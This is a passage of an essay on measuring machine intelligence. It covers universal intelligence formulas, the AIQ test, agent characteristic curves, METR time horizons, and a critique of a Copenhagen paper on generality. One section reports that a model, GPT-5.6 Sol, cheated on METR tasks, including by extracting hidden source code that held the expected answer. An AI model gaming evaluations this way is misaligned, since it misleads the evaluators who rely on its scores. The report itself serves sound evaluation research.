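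| | Maze | Auction | Total if the maze weighs 0.5 and the auction 0.25 | Total if the maze weighs 0.25 and the auction 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.275 |
| Agent B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.475 |

Neither agent has changed, so the result depends on which environment is simpler, and that depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer whose programs describe the environments. Any such machine can run every computable environment, but each has its own programming language, and a program that is short in one may be long in another. Legg and Veness give the example of a machine resembling the programming language Lisp, which would favour environments that are easy to describe using lists, while one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

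Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Their main reassurance was a theorem that if a second machine can imitate the first by using a translation program, switching to the second lengthens no shortest description by more than the length of that program. An extra 100 bits hardly matter for a string of a trillion bits. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so 100 extra bits can reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) expected switching between simple machines to have little effect on highly intelligent agents, but conceded that it could be significant for agents less complex than the machine itself.

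The problem affects even AIXI, the most intelligent agent. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that a suitable choice of reference machine brings AIXI's score as close to zero as one likes. One way uses a trap environment, in which whatever action AIXI would take first leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. A new reference machine reads the first seven bits of each program. If they are all zeros, it runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. Otherwise it runs the trap.

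The new machine can do everything the old one could, with programs only seven bits longer. But 127 of the 128 possible seven-bit openings lead to the trap, so the trap gets at least 127/128 of the weight. (This counts every program for an environment, not only the shortest. Leike and Hutter treat the two ways of weighting as equivalent.) AIXI, built for the old machine, scores at most 1/128, while an agent that makes a different first move scores at least 127/128, whatever it does afterwards.

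Leike and Hutter also proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it arbitrarily close to the maximum score. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

One could reply that nobody would choose a machine with a trap in it. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but they could find no satisfactory definition of a natural one. One idea is to require a short translator to and from some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by letting machines simulate one another at random, with short translators more likely than long ones, and looking for a stable distribution, but none exists.

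Legg and Veness mention a better defence, which is to let agents practise on sample environments before the test. AIXI would then do well whichever reference machine was chosen, since it could learn to avoid the trap. More limited agents' scores would still depend on that choice.

The formula's preference for simple environments is open to question even if everyone agrees on a machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Success in simple environments is not necessarily worth more to anyone, even though it may be sensible for an agent to try simple explanations first. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts with no knowledge of the Earth. Google's self-driving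 system would drive better, though it would do worse at almost everything unrelated to driving.

To bring in such knowledge, Legg and Hutter suggested measuring how long a description of the environment needs to be for someone who already has, say, Wikipedia. Environments that resemble our world would then count as simpler and get more weight. The evaluator would have to choose the body of knowledge, and so would again be choosing the weights.

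### Attempts to build a test

No method can calculate *K* for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter one produces, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. The C-test, an earlier test by José Hernández-Orallo, avoided this problem by using a form of complexity that also counts running time. It asked people to continue sequences such as a, a, z, c, y, e, x. (The answer is g, because two sequences alternate, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other skipping every second letter.) But finding the complexity of a single 15-symbol program meant running more than two trillion programs. Legg and Hutter also thought the test missed something important, because the person taking it only watches a pattern and never has to act.

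In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) developed the idea of an *anytime* test for any biological or artificial system, present or future, whatever its ability or speed. Ordinary IQ tests were unsuitable. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), Sanghi and Dowe had written simple programs in 2003 that scored about as well on them as a person would. New Atlas reported that a tester can stop the anytime test at any moment and continue later, and that the estimate becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. This suits a definition with infinitely many terms, since any real test has to stop somewhere. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also proposed that an agent acting at random should score zero.

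Legg and Veness adopted that baseline in their own test, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. They avoided calculating *K* by generating programs at random. Every extra bit halves the chance of producing a particular program, so simple environments turn up more often without anyone having to weight them. The steps are:

1. Generate a random program in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, to which they added a ninth that produces random values.
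2. Discard it if it lacks either an instruction to read input or one to write output, or if it takes more than 1,000 steps of computation in any round.
3. Let the agent interact with it for a fixed number of rounds, with rewards between −100 and 100.
4. Run it again with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random averages zero.
5. Repeat with many programs and average the results.

Legg and Veness tested five kinds of learning agent, from one that only tracked the average reward for each action to MC-AIXI, a workable approximation of AIXI. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked as expected, with MC-AIXI first. With fewer rounds, MC-AIXI ranked lower because it learned slowly, while the others kept their order. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. Small changes to the reference machine, such as the number of symbols it used, had little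 effect on the results.

This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because agreement with the designers' expectations is a weak check on a test, and all the variations were minor changes to the same machine. Legg and Veness counted the result as one data point and called the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the "most worrying potential problem" with the measure.

Random sampling solves a problem with the invented benchmarks, whose four tasks came from no stated population. Legg and Veness specified a population and, for most agents, drew 10,000 random samples from it. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average reward per round in a plain random sample of that size is within 2.7 points of the true value, on a scale from −100 to 100, with 95 per cent confidence. This justifies a conclusion about the agent's average over untried environments from the same population, but not about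 its performance in any one of them, such as chess.

For the same reason, it is hard to say what result would count against the score. A second random sample with a very different average would suggest an error in the test, but failure at chess would barely count against it. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues that illustrates the difficulty. In small artificial worlds with three, six or nine possible states, people did no better than a simple learning algorithm. Legg and Veness suspected that the worlds had a simple random structure that suits algorithms better than people. They may well be right, but on a strict generality view the scores were correct for that set of worlds, so one can object only to the choice of worlds.

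An evaluator who wants to follow Legg and Hutter's definition should therefore fix the reference machine before seeing how any agent performs, and publish it with the scores. The evaluator must also reset the agent after each environment, or give every agent the same practice. No test can give the exact value of Υ, because every test leaves out programs that run too long. BF is easy to sample from, but Legg and Veness found that many of its longer programs produced environments they could not understand. They thought that a machine modelled on the real world, in which each challenge came up as often as it does in life, would be better calibrated but far harder to build. Its builder would first have to find out how often each challenge comes up, because the formula does not include that information.

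## Success plotted against difficulty: separating capability from generality

Legg and Hutter weight environments by simplicity, not difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, start from difficulty instead. They order tasks from easiest to hardest and plot how often an agent succeeds at each level, which gives an *agent characteristic curve*.

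Without such an ordering, a set of scores is easy to misread. In the invented benchmark table, B's low score on floor plans made it look like a specialist, but if the floor-plan questions were much harder than the others, B may have no special weakness. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake. Two agents both average 62.5 per cent over six tasks. The first scores above zero on every task and looks like an all-rounder, while the second fails two tasks completely. But the first agent gets every problem of one particular kind wrong, however easy, while the second solves the easy problems of every kind and fails the hard ones.

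### Capability and spread

Write ψ(*h*) for the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that an agent solves. Its *capability* is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> ψ(*h*) d*h*.

An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. Unlike an average score, capability does not depend on how many tasks the test contains at each level. Suppose a test has one task at each of ten levels and the agent solves the easiest five, for an average of 50 per cent. If the tester adds a second task at each of those five levels, the average rises to 67 per cent, but the capability is still 5.

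The other measure describes how sharply the curve falls. It uses the quantity

*M* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*,

which, divided by Ψ, gives the average difficulty of the agent's successes, *H*. If the agent has a clean cut-off, its successes run evenly from 0 up to Ψ, so *H* is half of Ψ and 2*H* − Ψ is zero. Successes further out make *H* larger. Multiplying 2*H* − Ψ by Ψ and taking the square root gives the *spread*, in the same units as difficulty:

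*S* = √((2*H* − Ψ)Ψ) = √(2*M* − Ψ²).

*Generality* is 1/*S*. In this sense it is a property that one agent can have more of than another, which a realist can measure as readily as someone who holds the generality view. (Dhar and colleagues later reused the measure with a changed formula.)

Here are four invented agents on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. All four solve half of the tasks.

| Agent | Capability Ψ | Average difficulty of successes *H* | Spread *S* |
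|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Falls steadily from 100% at 0 to 0% at 10 | 5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

For the clean cut-off, (2 × 2.5 − 5) × 5 = 0, so generality is infinite. For the agent that solves half the tasks at every level, (2 × 5 − 5) × 5 = 25, which makes the spread 5 and the generality 0.2.

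Suppose the third agent solves every verbal problem and no spatial one. Its cut-off is 10 for verbal problems and 0 for spatial ones, and the standard deviation of those two cut-offs is 5, the same as the spread. This equality holds for any curve that never rises. Spread can therefore reveal that an agent is specialised even if the tester has not sorted the tasks into kinds. But an agent whose success on each task depended on a coin toss would produce the same flat curve, so a large spread can mean that an agent is either specialised or erratic. To tell which, the tester has to give it the same tasks several times.

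Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also rescale spread so that they can compare tests with different difficulty scales. *Normalised generality* is 1 for a clean cut-off, 0 for an agent that does equally well at every level, and −1 for one that solves only the hardest tasks. (For every value above 0, the formula as printed takes the square root of a negative number, so the published values presumably come from a version that treats the sign separately.)

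### Measurements of people, animals and programs

The main results are these:

| Subjects | Task | What sets the difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 496 people | Mazes | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 48 people, 12 programs | Letter series | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1,472 people, 5 macaques, 6 neural networks | Recognising objects | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
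| 10 rats | Remembering odours | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 419 classifiers | Identifying irises | Similar flowers of other species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| 419 classifiers | Identifying irises | Conditions needed to identify the flower | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 12 chess programs | 2005 world championship | Opponent's final score | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| 23 AI systems and a human reference | 45 Atari games | Share of systems doing worse than the human | 0.88 | −0.01 |
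| 53 orangutans | 5 physical tasks | Rankings on each task | 0.74 | 0.13 |

The letter series, taken from the C-test, show most clearly that an individual's capability and generality can differ. Two of the programs, which looked for regular steps through the alphabet, reached capabilities between 11 and 12, and one of them beat a human subject whose curve the paper prints beside the program's. But both programs were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series built on regular steps and failed easy ones built on other patterns. The paper also mentions the reverse case, describing the language models of 2021 as reasonably good at a wide range of very simple tasks.

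Each person attempted 23 mazes, and their capability barely predicted their generality. About 13 per cent did worse on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the results, and no single factor accounted for more than 12.3 per cent of the variance. Spearman's method would have found no substantial general ability, yet some of these people solved nearly every maze up to a certain difficulty and almost none beyond it. The strength of *g* describes a population, so it can be weak in a group that contains very general individuals or strong in one that contains a few specialists.

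The correlation of 0.92 for object recognition deserves less trust. It comes from eight groups of subjects, and the images covered so narrow a range of difficulty that, as the paper acknowledges, the design may have produced the correlation. The scores on the least distorted images are more informative. People and macaques always scored above 60 per cent on these, while none of the neural networks did so consistently.

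### Changing the mix of tasks

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) draws a related distinction between IQ scores and *g* scores from human tests. A *g* score estimates a person's level of the general factor, and it depends less on the mix of tasks in the test than an IQ score does.

A realist can use the stability of *g* scores across the three separately designed batteries to argue that *g* behaves more like a measurement of something real than like an average. Two thermometers should give nearly the same reading for a patient because both respond to the patient's temperature. An average of task scores has no such reason to stay the same when the tasks change. But Thomson's bonds would produce the same stability.

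Using *g* for machines raises a further problem, because a system's score depends on which other systems take the test. Unlike people, software is easy to copy, so someone could add a hundred copies of a program that solves only one kind of hard problem. The copies would change the correlations between tasks so much that the ordinary systems might look unusual. Capability and spread avoid this problem, provided that the difficulty scale is not derived from other systems' results.

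However, they still depend on the mix of tasks. The agent that solves every verbal problem and no spatial one has a capability of 5 if half of the problems at each difficulty level are verbal, and 8 if four-fifths are.

### Where the difficulty scale comes from

A tester can base difficulty on the task itself, for example on the number of odours a rat has to remember or the resources needed to find a solution. The advantage is that the scale exists before anyone takes the test. But there may be several reasonable scales, and they may give different results, as they did for the irises. One scale counted how many of the ten flowers most similar to the one in question belonged to another species. The other counted the conditions a decision tree needed to identify the flower. The most capable classifier was a neural network on the first scale and a linear discriminant, a much simpler method,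 on the second, and the correlation between capability and generality changed sign.

The alternative is to derive difficulty from results, so that the tasks most agents fail count as the hardest. This works for almost any set of tasks, but difficulty then depends again on which agents are tested. It also makes a fairly high average generality likely, since the group as a whole must do better on the tasks rated easy. This is one reason to be cautious about the high figures for the chess programs and the orangutans.

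The choice of difficulty range also matters for older claims about *g*. Spearman found that the average correlation between tests was 0.78 in a low-ability group but only 0.47 in a normal-ability group, and concluded that general ability matters less as people become more able. But able people may find the same questions too easy to need much reasoning. Hernández-Orallo recounts that when Fogarty and Stankov gave the abler group harder problems in 1995, the effect disappeared, and that group even showed higher correlations. The 2021 data also show no substantial loss of generality among more capable subjects, except on one of the two scales for irises.

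Low generality is ambiguous for the same reason. The ten rats did almost as well with many odours to remember as with few. The rats may have been erratic, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that the task measures a limited working memory. An evaluator therefore needs an independent reason to trust the difficulty scale before treating the curve as evidence about the agent.

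### Human working time as difficulty

A third measure of difficulty is how long a task takes people. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses this measure in its *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

To obtain the human times in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times. AI agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the system can work alone for two hours.

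A task's length is not quite the same as its difficulty, and METR makes some allowance for this. It would not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. It wants tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as finding the bugs in a complicated program.

METR then fits an agent characteristic curve, using an *item response model*, in which the chance of success depends on the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty. In the version set out by METR (2026), both are logarithms of time. If *T* is the system's 50 per cent horizon, *L* is the length of the task and *p* is the chance of success, the model is equivalent to

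*p*/(1 − *p*) = (*T*/*L*)<sup>β</sup>,

where β sets how steeply the curve falls.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's figures for that model on its original set of tasks. The 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had then recorded. The 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. These two numbers are enough to find the slope:

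1. At 27 minutes the chance of success is 0.8, so the left-hand side is 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. The ratio of the horizons is 289/27, or 10.7, so 10.7<sup>β</sup> = 4.
3. Taking logarithms, β = 1.386/2.371 = 0.585.
4. A doubling of task length adds 0.693 to its natural logarithm, so the slope per doubling is 0.585 × 0.693, or about 0.4.

Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds. The model predicts 60 per cent success on tasks of 2 hours 25 minutes and 40 per cent on tasks of 9 hours 38 minutes, four times as long. With a slope of 2 per doubling, the 80 per cent horizon would have been about three hours. In the 2021 paper's terms, the spread is about four and a half doublings, or a factor of more than 20 in task length.

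Because the slope is so shallow, the time a task takes people only weakly predicts whether Claude Opus 4.5 will complete it. The model will fail some short tasks and complete some very long ones, but it could still be consistent on any given task. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5, on tasks close to its own horizon, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the scatter is therefore between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task, as one would expect if the model has different cut-offs for different kinds of work or if human time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for it.

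Errors in the human times will also flatten the curve, because they misplace tasks along it. METR estimates that four-fifths of its researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. By a rough calculation, errors of that size would account for only about a ninth of the variance implied by the slope for Claude Opus 4.5. Failures on very short tasks may matter more. The logistic model predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data for the later Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50 per cent horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one.

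The apparent differences in slope are not good evidence that Claude Opus 4.5 is less general than its rivals, because they may be mostly noise. When METR tested how well versions of its statistical model predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit, one slope for all systems did better than a separate slope for each. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis using another item response model, goes further, contending that the 80 per cent horizons are wrong by an order of magnitude.

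### New tasks, and a model that cheated

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 289 minutes to 320 and GPT-5's from 138 to 214, while the horizon of one version of the much older GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to chance variation between runs. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people had been timed completing only five of them. In March METR corrected a fitting mistake that had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and the correction lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

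A different problem arose in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same *harness*, the software through which a model takes a test. In one task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50 per cent horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because no data remained for several of the long tasks. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

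Someone who holds the generality view can defend the usual rule, since the instructions were part of the task and the model broke them. But it is harder to determine what the model is able to do, because a run with cheating does not show whether it could have solved the task honestly. The 11.3-hour estimate may well be too low, while the 270-hour estimate gives the model credit for work it did not do. No rule for marking the existing runs can establish what it would have done without cheating, since that depends on a capacity underlying the score.

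On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at work that calls for judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If such judgment tasks take people no more time than software tasks that the same models complete, human time cannot serve as a single difficulty scale for both.

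Naam makes a similar complaint about software and research work itself in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues from OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI that horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than the METR chart suggests, and that the gap is growing. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and does not claim that its own horizon carries over unchanged to other work. A system with cut-offs that far apart would have a large spread, and so a low generality, even if its success at software fell off sharply at a single task length.

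## The Copenhagen argument that evaluation needs generality and not intelligence

Dhar and colleagues, from the computer science and philosophy departments of the University of Copenhagen, argue that evaluators should report how widely a system succeeds without deciding whether intelligence lies behind the success. Their paper, written in November 2025 for a benchmarking workshop at the EurIPS conference, identifies three assumptions that people tend to make together when they treat test scores as a measure of intelligence: stability, realism and generality. Generality here means only that a system should do well at many kinds of task. They conclude that evaluation needs generality and can drop stability and realism.

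A search found no published replies to the paper, so the calculations and most of the objections that follow come from working through the paper's own formulas.

### Puzzle scores and practical scores

Dhar and colleagues begin with evidence that tests of intelligence predict little else. One chart compares models' scores on ARC, a family of grid puzzles, with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Another shows scores on three benchmarks of more practical tasks: answering questions, picking out names and similar items from a text, and programming. The researchers report that a model with a higher ARC score is not necessarily better on LMArena, and that ARC scores do not reliably predict performance on practical work either.

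They call the correlation "limited", but neither the text nor the captions give a coefficient. "Not necessarily better" could be true even if the correlation were quite strong. Small samples add to the uncertainty. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 could come from a true correlation between about −0.2 and 0.86.

If the correlation really is weak, ARC is a poor guide to which chatbot people will like. A realist can reply that voters on LMArena also respond to tone and length, which have little to do with intelligence. Weak correlations are a problem for averages too, because if success at one task is a poor predictor of success at another, a high average is a poor predictor of success at any particular task. Dhar and colleagues don't report a generality score for any model, so their charts cannot show that such a score would have predicted people's preferences better than ARC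 does.

Their other opening argument is that nobody agrees on what intelligence is. Psychologists, neuroscientists and educational researchers have offered incompatible accounts since Spearman and Thomson. This disagreement is a good reason to state exactly what a test measures but a weaker reason to think there is nothing to measure, since people used thermometers for well over a century before they agreed on what heat was.

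### Three definitions and three robots

The formal part of the paper starts with a set of tasks. *Q* is the task distribution, and *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*t*) is model *M*'s score on task *t*, from 0 to 1. Each assumption then gives a different meaning to "evaluating *M*":

| Assumption | Evaluation of model *M* | Extra ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | *E*<sub>G</sub>(*M*) = mean of *f*<sub>*M*</sub>(*t*) over *Q* | None |
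| Stability | *E*<sub>S</sub>(*M*) = *F*(scores on the tasks in *S*) | A fixed set of tasks *S* and a fixed rule *F* for combining the scores |
| Realism | *E*<sub>R</sub>(*M*) = mean of *g*<sub>*t*</sub>(*I*(*M*)) over *Q* | A list *I*(*M*) of *k* numbers describing the model's intelligence, and a rule *g*<sub>*t*</sub> for each task |

To show that someone can accept generality without stability or realism, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer trains for average performance across all three sports and gets a robot whose skills transfer flexibly. The stability engineer decides in advance that only handball and badminton count, and the robot excels at both but fails at polo. The realism engineer postulates a general "athletic intelligence" and gets stuck because the sports make incompatible demands.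 For example, changing the robot's settings to improve its badminton may spoil its polo. Dhar and colleagues argue that no finite *I*(*M*) can capture all of these demands.

The story supports the modest and correct conclusion that a person can want a robot that plays several sports without believing in athletic intelligence or in a definitive list of sports.

But Dhar and colleagues stipulate the outcomes. The generality engineer trains the robot for polo and the stability engineer does not, and that difference is enough to explain why the stability engineer's robot fails at polo. If the test also included rowing, which neither robot has trained for, the generality engineer's robot would have no guarantee of success either. And if getting better at badminton makes a robot worse at polo, every engineer faces that problem, whatever they believe about intelligence. The winning robot is supposed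 to have learned "a representation that transfers flexibly across all tasks". *I*(*M*) stands for exactly this kind of shared representation, and *g*<sub>*t*</sub> stands for the separate routines that turn it into throws and strokes.

### A formula that fits every table

A finite list *I*(*M*) always works for three sports, because it can simply be the robot's three scores. Even one number is enough. In the invented benchmark table, *I* can be 1 for system A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and *g*<sub>*t*</sub> can look up the score for each task. For floor plans, it turns 1 into 80 per cent, 2 into 40 and 3 into 40. The realism formula then reproduces the whole table, and the same method works for any other table. So the formula as written can never be false, and *E*<sub>R</sub> can always be made equal to *E*<sub>G</sub>.

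The realist's claim about *I* has content only if the realist restricts it. Suppose that *I* is a single number and that a higher *I* never lowers a score. Then every task must rank the systems in the same order, apart from ties. The invented table refutes this version, because B beats A at algebra but loses to A on floor plans.

A version with two numbers, one for floor plans and one for the other three tasks, still fits the scores. It could still be wrong, because it implies that C, which is lower than A on both numbers, should never beat A at summarising contracts or any other task. It also applies to new systems. If system D scores 70 at algebra, its number for the three tasks falls between C's and A's, so its programming score should lie between C's 35 and A's 75.

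Adding a number for every task would again let the formula fit any set of scores. Scores therefore can't refute a realist who won't say how many numbers there are or what the rules *g*<sub>*t*</sub> look like. The complaint that intelligence adds nothing to an evaluation is fair against that kind of realist.

### The average gives way to a curve

Dhar and colleagues use agent characteristic curves to argue that generality is necessary. Two models can have the same mean score even though one fails only trivial tasks and the other fails only the hardest. An evaluator who uses only the mean cannot tell them apart or predict what will happen when the tasks get harder.

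This is a good argument, but it also rules out *E*<sub>G</sub>, which uses only the mean. From here on, the paper measures generality by a different quantity, Γ = 1/*S*, where *S* is the spread of the curve. The story of the engineers was about *E*<sub>G</sub>, so it doesn't support any claim about Γ.

Dhar and colleagues say that they follow the generality metric of Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, but their formula for spread is different:

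*S*² = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>∞</sup> (*h* − *h̄*)² ψ(*h*) d*h*,

where *h̄* is the average difficulty of the model's successes. The original formula measures how far the curve departs from a clean cut-off. The new one measures how far the successes lie from their own average, and a capable model's successes naturally cover a wide range. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty *H* and nothing beyond, *h̄* is *H*/2, and

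*S*² = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*H*</sup> (*h* − *H*/2)² d*h* = *H*³/12.

Here is what the two formulas give for five invented models, on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10:

| Model | Γ, original formula | Γ, Copenhagen formula |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 2, nothing above | Infinite | 1.22 |
| Solves everything up to 10 | Infinite | 0.11 |
| Solves everything up to 5, nothing above | Infinite | 0.31 |
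| Solves nothing up to 5, everything above | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Solves 1% of tasks at every level | 1.01 | 1.10 |

The Copenhagen formula gives the model that solves everything one-eleventh the generality of the model that stops succeeding at difficulty 2, and one-tenth that of the model that solves one task in a hundred. The third and fourth models are a version of the pair that started the argument, since one fails only hard tasks and the other fails only easy ones. Their means are equal, and the new formula also gives them equal generality.

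This is probably a slip, because Dhar and colleagues describe a small spread as success on the easier tasks followed by a clean decline, which fits the original formula and not theirs. Dividing *S*² by the model's capability, to make it an ordinary variance, would not fix the problem, because Γ would still fall from 1.73 for a cut-off at 2 to 0.35 for a cut-off at 10. The simplest fix is to return to the original formula.

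Even then, Γ could not do everything that Dhar and colleagues want from it. They call it the only element that makes evaluations comparable across environments, but in the original metric a system with a cut-off at difficulty 2 and one with a cut-off at difficulty 10 are both infinitely general, so an evaluator must report capability too. They also expect the measure to stay stable when the task distribution shifts, but the curve still depends on the mix of tasks at each difficulty. At this step, they argue against stability on the mistaken ground that fixing the tasks removes the difficulty structure. The mazes that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used were a fixed set, and each had a known difficulty.

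### Ten tasks or ten thousand questions

The paper's main theorem is meant to show that testing on many tasks gives better guarantees about new ones. An evaluator draws *n* tasks at random from *Q* and asks *m* questions on each. The theorem limits the gap between a model's average error on the test and its average error over the whole of *Q*. Leaving out constants and the terms for confidence and for the variety of possible models, the proof goes like this:

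1. On any one task, *m* questions give the model's true error to within about 1/√*m*.
2. The average of the true errors on *n* random tasks gives the average over *Q* to within about 1/√*n*.
3. By the triangle inequality, the total gap is at most the sum, 1/√*m* + 1/√*n*.
4. The bound for many tasks is 1/√(*nm*).

The paper gives no argument for moving from step 3 to step 4. Its appendix derives the sum in more detail and ends with it. With 10 tasks of 1,000 questions each, the sum is 0.03 + 0.32, or about 0.35, while the formula in step 4 gives 0.01.

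As *m* grows, 1/√(*nm*) shrinks to zero, but the sum never falls below 0.32. The sum is the correct formula here, because we would not learn how a model does at tasks outside the test from a million extra algebra questions. With the constants put back, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 43 percentage points for ten random tasks, even if the evaluator knows the model's exact score on each. Treating the 10,000 questions as if each came from a separately drawn task would give a margin of 1.4 points.

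For a single model, however, the rate 1/√(*nm*) does describe how precisely the test measures its average on *those same ten tasks*. The promised improvement by a factor of √*n* also holds for the whole of *Q* if the error of a one-task test is corrected. Dhar and colleagues give that error as 1/√*m*, but a one-task test also has error from the variation between tasks. Using ten random tasks instead of one reduces both kinds of error by a factor of √10.

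An evaluator with money for 10,000 questions should therefore usually spread them over as many tasks as possible. This argument supports the paper's practical advice better than the printed theorem does. But it assumes that tasks are drawn at random, and few people choose benchmark tasks that way. They tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark, and adding more of these won't correct for the ones they leave out.

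### Whether a representative sample brings stability back

Dhar and colleagues reject permanent lists of core tasks. They write that generality requires only "a diverse and representative sample of tasks at evaluation time". But in any given test, that sample is a fixed set *S*, and taking the mean is a fixed rule *F*. Every estimate of *E*<sub>G</sub> that anyone can calculate is therefore also an *E*<sub>S</sub>.

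Afterwards, someone who believes in stability keeps using *S*, while someone who believes only in generality can draw a new sample, which developers have had no chance to train their models on.

Evaluation still needs a weaker kind of stability. A firm that tests a model in March and uses it until December has to assume that December's work will resemble the tasks sampled in March. Comparing this year's models with last year's requires either the same tasks or two samples from an unchanged *Q*. For instance, when METR enlarged its task set, its time horizon estimates for the same models changed.

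Calling a sample "representative" also leaves open what it represents. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises definitions of general AI that claim true generality, and appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem of Wolpert and Macready (1997), by which no single learning or optimisation method works best for every problem. The theorem is no objection to *E*<sub>G</sub> with a stated *Q*, since a high average doesn't require being the best at everything. But if all conceivable problems counted equally, every method would have the same average, so whether some methods score higher than others depends on the choice of *Q*.

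Whether *E*<sub>G</sub> measures breadth also depends on *Q*. Dhar and colleagues consider the objection that someone may need only a specialised system. They reply that narrow systems are often brittle and hard to maintain, especially when the tasks keep changing. But a hospital that wants to read one kind of scan could reasonably put all the weight in *Q* on that task, and the system with the highest *E*<sub>G</sub> might then be unable to do anything else.

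### The appeal to Occam's razor

The last argument against realism is that evaluators do not need it. Dhar and colleagues allow that intelligence may exist, but claim that "its invocation in evaluation adds conceptual weight without operational gains". Scores on different tasks can correlate because the tasks make overlapping demands, as with Thomson's bonds, or because of shared *inductive biases*, the tendencies that lead a learning system to prefer some solutions to others. By Occam's razor, if these explain the correlations, there is no reason to add intelligence as another explanation.

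However, Thomson's bonds are also hidden causes, and there are many more of them. An inductive bias is a property of the model that helps explain its success on many tasks. Someone who accepts these explanations rejects the idea of one general capacity but still believes that something real lies behind the scores. In the paper's notation, *I*(*M*) has become a long list. So the razor may remove a *single* intelligence, but it does not remove realism as the paper's own formula defines it.

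The argument is also in tension with the charts at the beginning of the paper, where weak correlations between tests are used as evidence against intelligence. Now the correlations are accepted as real but explained another way. Both claims could be true of different tasks. But if intelligence is rejected whether the correlations are weak or strong, its defenders should ask what result would have counted in its favour.

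### The realist's reply

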